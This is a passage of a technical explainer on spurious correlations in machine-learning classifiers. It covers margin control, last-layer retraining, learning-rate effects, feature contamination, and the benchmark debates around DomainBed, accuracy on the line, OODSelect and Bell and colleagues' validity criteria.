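The maximum-margin classifier provably relies more on colour than on shape if the exceptions are few, the noise has enough dimensions, and colour is on a large enough scale. This can happen even when the model has fewer parameters than there are training examples. The scale condition matters because someone who saw the feature columns could rescale them. The scale factor is meant to imitate the tendency of networks to learn the attribute first.

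Their remedy, margin control, changes the loss so that very large margins are no longer rewarded. For a score $f(x)$, one version minimises

$$\ell_{log}+\lambda |f(x)|^2$$

and another uses $\lambda\log(1+|f(x)|^2)$ as the penalty. The reason is that shape alone gives every image the same margin, while colour gives the exceptions smaller margins than the rest. They prove that if a linear classifier in their example has equal margins on all the training images, and there are more images than weights, it must use shape alone. This relies on shape having the same value throughout a class. In the example with ambiguous shapes, the shape rule's own margins are unequal.

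The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over two runs. The last three columns come from settings chosen by average accuracy over the classes, without group labels.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | Civil-Comments | CelebA, no group labels | Waterbirds, no group labels | Civil-Comments, no group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| JTT | 75.2% | 71.7% | 69.9% | 53.3% | 71.7% | 53.4% |
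| Squared penalty | 81.4% | 80.5% | 69.9% | 70.3% | 78.7% | 67.8% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 82.8% | 78.2% | 68.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 66.8% |

Margin control is most useful when even the validation data has no attribute labels. Average accuracy is a better guide here than in the original two-clue example, because a predictor must also get the exceptions right to reach 100%.

### Features the network has already learned

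Another common explanation is simplicity bias, a tendency to learn simple features before complex ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested networks on data with one simple feature and several complex ones, each of which was enough on its own to predict the label. Randomising the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while randomising all the complex ones had no effect.

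Recent theory describes when this happens. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, in its model, a network learns the attribute faster at first if

$$\beta^s(2\alpha-1)>\beta^c$$

where $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of attribute and core feature, and $\alpha$ is the attribute's rate of agreement with the label. At 90% agreement, the attribute has to be more than 1.25 times as strong. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a label that depends on whether two binary inputs differ, so neither input is informative alone. Adding a simple attribute makes a sample size that was previously sufficient too small for a two-layer network to learn the rule.

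Puli and colleagues point out that learning the attribute first doesn't explain why a network would fail to learn the core feature later. Networks often do learn the core feature. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on versions of Waterbirds, then measured their worst-group accuracy with and without the backgrounds.

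| Background agrees with label in training | Normal test images | Background removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any birds on the wrong background could recognise birds almost as well as the others when the background was removed. These networks had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, which probably supplied many of the features. But Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results for networks trained from scratch on pairs of small images, one simple and one complex. The main exception paired digits with photographs of cars and trucks. When the digit matched the label in every training example, the researchers couldn't recover the vehicle well from the network's features, but they could when it matched in 99% of examples.

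A network's last layer combines its features into scores for the classes. In one experiment, researchers discarded this layer, trained a new one on a small, held-out dataset with groups of equal size, and left the rest of the network unchanged.

| Worst-group accuracy | ERM | New last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
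| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Much of ERM's failure on these datasets comes from how it weights the useful features it has already learned. Retraining the last layer still requires someone to record the attribute for the balanced dataset, and the existing features can limit how much it helps. When shape and texture conflicted in a test image, an ImageNet network classified it by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on such images gave 81.4%.

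### Large learning rates

In the margin-control experiments, tuning only the learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) changed ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA by more than 20 points. Puli and colleagues suggest that high values of both keep margins from becoming too unequal.

In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) systematically tested the effect of the learning rate. They usually held it constant until a network fitted all its training data, used no other regularisation, and averaged results over at least three runs. In their version of Colored MNIST, the digit determines the label, and the colour disagrees with the label in 2.5% of training images. Double MNIST images show two digits, one used as the label and the other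 as the attribute. MNIST-CIFAR pairs digits with photographs.

| Dataset and network | Lowest accuracy across learning rates | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Colored MNIST, ResNet18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Double MNIST, ResNet50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| MNIST-CIFAR, fully connected | 35.2% | 35.4% |
| CelebA, Swin Transformer (worst group) | 40.9% | 48.2% |

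Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate until training became unstable. The gain ranged from enormous to negligible, and was modest on CelebA. Changing other settings could also help. On Colored MNIST, varying the learning rate gave a best ResNet18 accuracy of 92.2%, and varying a loss that emphasises difficult examples gave 91.8%.

Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect to confident mistakes. Suppose a network follows colour, which gives the wrong label for 25 of 1,000 images. If the network's scores have size 1, those 25 exceptions account for about 10% of the total log loss. If the scores have size 5, they account for 95%, because the loss on a mistake keeps growing while the loss on a correct answer almost disappears. Large steps make the scores grow quickly while the network still follows colour, so training then concentrates on the exceptions, much as if they had been given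 more weight. In their experiments, test accuracy was higher for networks in which the exceptions had made up a larger share of the loss at some point in training.

They dispute the explanation based on equal margins. If it were right, large learning rates should bring the average losses on ordinary images and exceptions closer together. On Double MNIST, the ratio between these losses was 0.0095 with a small learning rate and 0.0000074 with a large one, although the large one gave better test accuracy.

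### Failure without a correlation

Networks can even depend on features uncorrelated with the label in training. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted most photographs of cats and dogs blue and a few green, regardless of the animal. When all the test photographs were green, a network's accuracy fell by at least 20 points. They trace the drop to a less visible correlation between the label and differences in the colour channels.

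Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Feature Contamination* that no such hidden correlation is necessary. In their model, the core features determine the label, and the background features are independent of both the core features and the label. The background features are positive in training and negative at test.

The cause is a common type of artificial neuron, the ReLU, which outputs zero when its input is negative. During training, a neuron starts responding mainly to one class. Suppose a background feature averages 0.5, the classes are equally common, and the neuron is active for 99% of class 1 and 1% of class 0. Class 1 pushes the feature's weight up by an average of 0.2475 units per step, and class 0 pushes it down by only 0.0025. If the neuron were active for every image, the two pushes would cancel. The neuron therefore learns the background feature along with the core features,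 and a negative background value at test time can make its output zero.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network trained in this way reaches near-zero training risk but still has substantial test risk. A network without the ReLUs doesn't accumulate the background features. Because the test backgrounds never occur in training, this is a diversity shift and falls outside the families that assume overlap. Balancing the groups wouldn't help, since the background is already independent of the label.

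They also trained networks to reproduce the features of CLIP, a large pretrained model that copes well with many shifts. The copies did about as well as CLIP on data like their training data, but on the ImageNet-based tests they closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary networks and CLIP. Feature contamination could explain this, but so could copies matching CLIP's features on the training images and not on others.

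### Which predictor training selects

Assumptions about the shift can establish that a good predictor exists and that the training distribution identifies it. For a guarantee about the trained network, we also need to know that training will select that predictor from those that fit the sample. In the example with ambiguous shapes, the shape rule and the maximum-margin classifier both fit all 100 training images and satisfy every assumption we could make about the training data, but only the shape rule classifies every test image correctly.

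A better training procedure can't replace the assumptions either. In the original two-clue example, where shape is right only 75% of the time, the squared penalty on scores would make a flexible network less confident, but the network would still predict the class that colour indicates. Margin control and average validation accuracy favour shape only if shape determines the label. Without knowing whether it does, one can't tell from a good training score whether changing the procedure will be enough.

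## Do the standard tests pose the problem as stated?

Most of the evidence about which methods work comes from benchmarks, which are public datasets with an agreed way of scoring. A benchmark can show whether a method handles correlation shift only if its test data contain a shift that makes ordinarily trained models perform worse. Researchers disagree about how many popular benchmarks contain such a shift.

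### Why ERM does so well on DomainBed

DomainBed is a collection of seven datasets, each with several environments. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) used it to compare nine algorithms under the same conditions, with three ways of choosing their settings. Carefully implemented ERM did as well as the best methods on every dataset. This may be because correlation shift matters little in practice, but there are other possible explanations.

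Test results depend partly on how researchers choose settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing them. In the two-clue example, a researcher who picked the trained network with the highest accuracy on held-out training images would keep one that follows colour, even if an invariance method had also produced one that follows shape. The method would then appear no better than ERM.

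Choosing settings by test accuracy avoids this, but it uses information that a real user wouldn't have. Yu (2024) warns in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that researchers may have done this in comparisons made before DomainBed. Information about the test data can also leak in through pretraining. Datasets such as PACS are too small to train a network from scratch, so researchers start from one already trained on other images, some of which may resemble the test set.

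Wang, Wu and Zhang, in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, attribute poor generalisation to the small number of training environments. They prove a hardness result about the number of environments a learner needs to achieve low error in a new one. PACS has only four environments, so at most three are available for training.

Another possibility is that relying on the attribute does no harm on these test sets. To distinguish this from a shortage of environments, we could train a network that can't use the attribute. If it beats ERM on the test set, the shift is harmful and the other methods have failed to deal with it. On Colored MNIST, the greyscale network reaches 73.0% accuracy, against 17.1% for ERM. We can't run this check on PACS, because nobody knows what to remove.

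Even Colored MNIST doesn't always pose the problem. Suppose colour agrees with the label in 90%, 80% and 10% of images in its three environments, and each environment is the test set in turn, with the other two, equally large, as training data.

| Colour agrees at test | Colour agrees in pooled training data | What ERM follows | ERM's test accuracy | Shape rule's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
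| 10% | 85% | colour | 10% | 75% |
| 80% | 50% | shape | 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 45% | shape | 75% | 75% |

Only the first row contains a harmful shift. A method that always learned the shape rule would gain 65 points on that row, but only 22 on the average of the three rows.

Adding a training environment can also remove the difficulty. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), worst-case accuracy remained very different from the median when colour agreed with the label 70% of the time in the extra environment. The two were much closer when colour mostly disagreed with the label there. The two-clue calculation predicts this, because ERM switches to colour at a pooled agreement rate of 75%. Pooling rates of 90%, 80% and 70% gives 80%, while replacing the 70% with 20% gives 63%.

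### Accuracy on the line

The other main argument that correlation shift is rare comes from comparing large numbers of trained networks. On many benchmarks, networks that are more accurate on held-out training data are also more accurate on test data from elsewhere. Miller and colleagues (2021) called this pattern "accuracy on the line". Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues note in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) that people have often taken the pattern as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are uncommon.

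Formally, the pattern holds for a collection of networks if some number $a$ and a small $\epsilon$ satisfy

$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{tr}(f))-a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{te}(f))\right|\le\epsilon$$

for every network $f$ in it. The function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. If $a$ is positive, the line slopes upwards. If $a$ is negative, networks that do better in training do worse at test.

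In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that an upward line is a defect of the benchmark. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a network relies on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. A related workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes such a condition, which requires the non-causal correlations either to reverse at test time or to become weak enough compared with the noise.

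The two-clue example shows why. Suppose that each network follows colour on a random share $s$ of images and shape on the rest, and that colour agrees with the label at rate $q$ at test. Then

$$\text{acc}_{tr}=0.75+0.15s,\qquad \text{acc}_{te}=0.75+(q-0.75)s$$

If $q$ is 0.8, relying on colour helps in both training and testing, so the line slopes upwards. If $q$ is 0.5, switching from shape to colour raises training accuracy from 75% to 90% but lowers test accuracy from 75% to 50%. The switch lowers test accuracy whenever $q$ is below 0.75, because shape is then the better clue, even if the association between colour and label doesn't reverse.

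In this calculation, the networks differ only in how much they rely on colour. Real networks also differ in how good they are generally. Suppose instead that every network follows colour on 20% of the images whose clues it recognises, follows shape on the others, and guesses when it doesn't recognise the clues. If it recognises them in a share $u$ of images and $q$ is 0.1, then

$$\text{acc}_{tr}=0.5+0.28u,\qquad \text{acc}_{te}=0.5+0.12u$$

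The line now slopes upwards despite the reversal. The best of these networks classifies 62% of test images correctly, 13 percentage points below the shape rule. An upward line is therefore good evidence against a harmful shift only if the collection includes networks that rely on the attribute to different degrees. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues cite 2023 work by Teney and others, who found other patterns on some real datasets when they used a more varied selection of networks.

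### Which datasets pass

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited leading datasets and found accuracy on the line in most of them. The datasets came from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection that includes medical images and online comments, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). Each result applies to a particular choice of training and test data, so the same dataset can pass with one test environment and fail with another, as Colored MNIST would.

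They suggest looking for better tests in natural interventions, such as a pandemic. The COVID-19 radiographs mentioned at the beginning could provide such a test, because shoulder height may stop predicting the label when staff change how they take scans.

The Stanford researchers recommend prioritising benchmarks without accuracy on the line and not relying on averages across datasets. This is sensible advice for testing resistance to correlation shift. The other benchmarks can still be useful, since a method may also need to handle new drawing styles or camera locations. OoD-Bench estimated that PACS and Terra Incognita contain a lot of this diversity shift and almost no correlation shift.

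### Searching a test set for failures

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues looked for harmful correlations inside test sets that show accuracy on the line. Their method, OODSelect, has three steps:

1. Train many different networks on the training environments and measure each one's accuracy on held-out training data.
2. Record which test examples each network classifies correctly.
3. Search for a subset of $S$ test examples on which the networks' accuracies have the lowest possible correlation with their training-distribution accuracies.

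Trying every subset would take too long. OODSelect therefore gives each example a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to minimise

$$\text{corr}(\text{acc}_{tr},\text{acc}_{te}^{s})+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

where the second term keeps the total weight close to $S$. The researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 networks per dataset. They used 60% of the networks for the search, 20% to choose its settings and the remaining 20% to measure the final correlations.

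For each dataset, the table shows the largest reported subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. It also shows the correlation on the same number of the hardest examples, those that the most networks get wrong. The last column uses ranks instead of accuracies, so a few unusual networks affect it less.

| Test set | Correlation, all examples | Size of subset | Correlation, subset | Correlation, hardest examples | Rank correlation, subset |
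|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | 0.84 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | 0.98 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| VLCS (object photographs) | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.23 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | 0.92 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.22 | −0.54 |
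| PACS | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.19 | 0.35 |

On all seven full test sets, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also tend to have higher out-of-distribution accuracy ("accuracy on the line"), but each set contains a subset on which this correlation is negative. The result is strongest for chest X-rays and CivilComments. On the X-rays, the correlation is −0.99 for one subset of 30,000 images, 0.85 for a random subset of the same size, and 0.26 for the 30,000 hardest images.

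The evidence is weaker elsewhere. On VLCS and Terra Incognita, the gap between the selected subset and the hardest examples is about the size of the standard errors. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that outliers don't drive their results, but the rank correlations for PACS and hospital 5 are positive, so a few networks with unusual accuracies may account for the negative values in those two cases.

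### Could the search create the effect?

A search through thousands of examples will always find some on which the better networks did worse by chance. Measuring the correlation on networks that weren't used in the search guards against this. If the mistakes were random, the selected examples would have no special relation to the new networks' accuracy, and the correlation wouldn't stay close to −0.99.

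The new networks could still resemble the old ones, for example because both sets include versions of the same architecture. The researchers therefore repeated the test with different architecture families in the two sets. For chest X-rays, this changed the strength of the correlation but not the researchers' conclusion.

So chance is an unlikely explanation of the strongest results. It's harder to say what the subsets mean, because such subsets can exist even when nothing changes between training and test. Take held-out images from the training distribution of the two-clue example, and the networks that follow colour on a share $s$ of images. Now remove the 22.5% of images where colour is right and shape is wrong. Accuracy on the rest is

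$$\frac{0.675+0.075(1-s)}{0.775}$$

As $s$ goes from 0 to 1, accuracy on a subset containing 77.5% of the images falls from 97% to 87%, while accuracy on the full set rises from 75% to 90%. The networks that do better on the full set therefore do worse on this subset, without any distribution shift.

Most images in that subset don't contribute to the effect. Every network classifies an image correctly when both clues are right and incorrectly when both are wrong. The effect comes only from images where shape is right and colour is wrong, which make up about a tenth of the subset. Similarly, better networks needn't do worse on every one of the 55,000 X-rays.

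The subset also may not belong to the shift family. Removing the images where only colour matched the label raises shape's agreement with the label from 75% to 97%, so the distribution of inputs within each group has changed. OODSelect can show that networks rely on something that fails for some examples, but not that a correlation shift separates the training data from the test data. Running the same search on held-out training data would help show how much the change of environment contributes.

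Labelling errors could produce the same pattern. When there are only two classes, a network is marked correct on a mislabelled image only if it misclassifies it, so better networks score worse on these images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues compare their subsets with the hardest examples partly to rule out such errors. But almost every network gets the very hardest examples wrong, so scores on them vary little. This is probably why many of the correlations for small sets of hard examples are exactly zero. Checking the labels of a sample of the selected images would be a better test.

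The researchers also looked for common features in the selected images. "Pleural Other", a category of findings around the lungs, appeared in 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of the full test set. In Terra Incognita, the selected photographs included partly hidden bobcats and infrared images, while the excluded ones included bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. If the training data contain few images like the selected ones, this is closer to diversity shift or attribute imbalance than to a change in the correlation between an attribute and the label. Automatically generated descriptions of the subsets were too inconsistent to settle the matter.

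Part of the disagreement is about the objective. If a correlation holds across the whole test set, someone who cares about average accuracy may reasonably decline to call it spurious. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues reply that a biased association, such as one between occupation and gender, can persist in both training and test data and still harm the people it doesn't fit. Their concern is similar to the one behind worst-group risk, which can be high even when the training and test distributions are the same.

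### Benchmarks with a known attribute also disagree

Waterbirds, CelebA and similar datasets avoid some of these problems because the attribute is recorded and the score is usually worst-group accuracy. But Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that these datasets often rank methods differently from one another. In Yang and colleagues' results, retraining the last layer was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++. Across methods, worst-group accuracies on the two datasets were negatively correlated.

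Bell and colleagues propose three criteria for a valid benchmark:

- ERM failure: a network trained by ERM does noticeably worse in some groups than in others.
- Discriminative power: different methods get different worst-group accuracies.
- Convergent validity: the benchmark agrees most with others that pose a similar difficulty.

The last criterion requires a measure of the difficulty that the spurious correlation causes. They use

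$$K=\log\frac{P(Y_{wg}\mid X_{wg},M_{RW})}{P(Y_{wg}\mid X_{wg},M_{ERM})}$$

where $X_{wg}$ and $Y_{wg}$ are the inputs and labels of the worst test group, $M_{ERM}$ is an ordinary network and $M_{RW}$ is the same kind of network trained with the groups reweighted. A high $K$ means that reweighting makes the correct labels of the worst group much more probable.

In the two-clue example, the worst group for ERM is one where colour is wrong. In this group, the best predictor for the training distribution gives the true class a probability of 1/4 when shape is right and 1/28 when shape is also wrong. After reweighting, these probabilities rise to 3/4 and 1/4. The logarithm of the true class's probability rises by an average of 1.31 per image, so $K$ is 1.31 if we average over the group.

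The usual alternative to $K$ is the mutual information between label and attribute, which measures only how strongly they are associated. Its value is the same for a colour network and a greyscale one, even though the greyscale network can't use colour. $K$ depends on the network as well as the data, so it reflects how easily that network learns the attribute and the intended task.

The table gives results for eight benchmarks. Spreads are standard deviations in percentage points. Convergent validity is the rate at which agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference in $K$ grows, so higher values are better.

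| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread of ERM's accuracy across groups | Spread of worst-group accuracy across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
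| ImageNetBG (photographs with varied backgrounds) | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG fails all three criteria. MultiNLI meets the first two but not the third. Its low $K$ suggests that the recorded attribute isn't the main reason for errors in its worst group. NICO++ has the lowest $K$, −0.47, which helps explain why it disagrees with Waterbirds, since the two measure different difficulties.

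The criteria involve some judgement. MetaShift passes the second with a spread of 3.0 points, and ImageNetBG fails it with 2.2. Convergent validity also assumes that $K$ captures what a benchmark should measure, and each estimate uses only a few other benchmarks. One of these is Citybirds, which Bell and colleagues made by giving the Waterbirds photographs urban and rural backgrounds. It has the same $K$ as Waterbirds and presumably agrees closely with it, which would raise the validity score of both.

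For someone with a new dataset, they recommend computing its $K$, finding the valid benchmark with the closest value and using the method that did best there. On five of the eight datasets tested, this matched or beat two ways of averaging over benchmarks. Compared with always using Group DRO, the best method on average over all benchmarks, it improved worst-group accuracy by only about a third of a point on average, and on MetaShift it was 3.6 points worse.

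Bell and colleagues also argue that nobody should use CelebA as a benchmark, despite its high scores, because its binary gender labels may reinforce harmful views.

### Language and vision-language models

The formal problem assumes a known training distribution and a family of possible test distributions. Neither is usually specified for a large pretrained model. The training data may include much of the public internet, and users can ask for almost anything.

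This makes even a good result hard to interpret. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested vision-language models, which learn from images and text, on the subsets that OODSelect had found, without first training them on the benchmarks. For these models, accuracy on the original training environments was positively correlated with accuracy on the selected subsets. The weakest correlations ranged from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon.

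They caution against concluding that these models are robust. The models had not been trained specifically on either set of images, so both sets may have been out-of-distribution for them. Or both may have been in their training data, since many of the datasets are public. In either case, the comparison no longer separates data that resemble the training distribution from data that don't.

In text classification, the training data are known and the argument is easier to apply. Stanford HAI reports that the benchmark audit also covered CivilComments and found spurious correlations to be a concern there. The OODSelect result for CivilComments is among the strongest in the table, but it is weak evidence about current conversational systems because it comes from relatively old language models, such as BERT and GPT-2.

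Bell and colleagues' analysis is also of little use for language. It includes only two text benchmarks, MultiNLI and CivilComments, and MultiNLI isn't valid by their criteria. That leaves no suitable benchmark to compare CivilComments with, because values of $K$ aren't comparable between different kinds of network.

Fine-tuning restores some of the missing structure because the additional training data are known. In the GRASP experiments, for example, the researchers could name both the task and the unwanted persona. To pose the full problem, they would also have to specify which combinations of task and persona may occur when the model is used, and how often.

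### What can be checked before deployment

If someone has recorded possible attributes, the simplest check is to measure accuracy in each group. A large gap shows that a change in group shares could lower average accuracy. Comparing ERM with a reweighted network, as $K$ does, shows whether reweighting would help the worst group. Both checks require enough examples in every group. Delzer and Bender's reproducibility study showed that the comparison becomes unreliable when a group has only a few examples.

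If labelled data is available from the setting where the classifier will be used, one can also test a varied collection of networks on it. If the networks that are more accurate on the training distribution are less accurate on this data, choosing a network by its accuracy on the training distribution is a mistake. If they are more accurate on this data too, that supports choosing this way for that setting, though the chosen network could still fail on particular groups or after a later change.

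Checks that use only the training data can't distinguish the shape world from the colour world, where shape's association with the label is the one that changes. In both, colour carries 0.53 bits of information about the label in training and shape carries 0.19. An audit for strong associations would therefore flag colour in both, even though it is the core feature in the colour world.

$K$ doesn't distinguish the two worlds either. It is 1.31 in both when computed from held-out training images whose colour is recorded. Reweighting in response would raise test accuracy from 10% to 75% in the shape world and lower it from 90% to 25% in the colour world.
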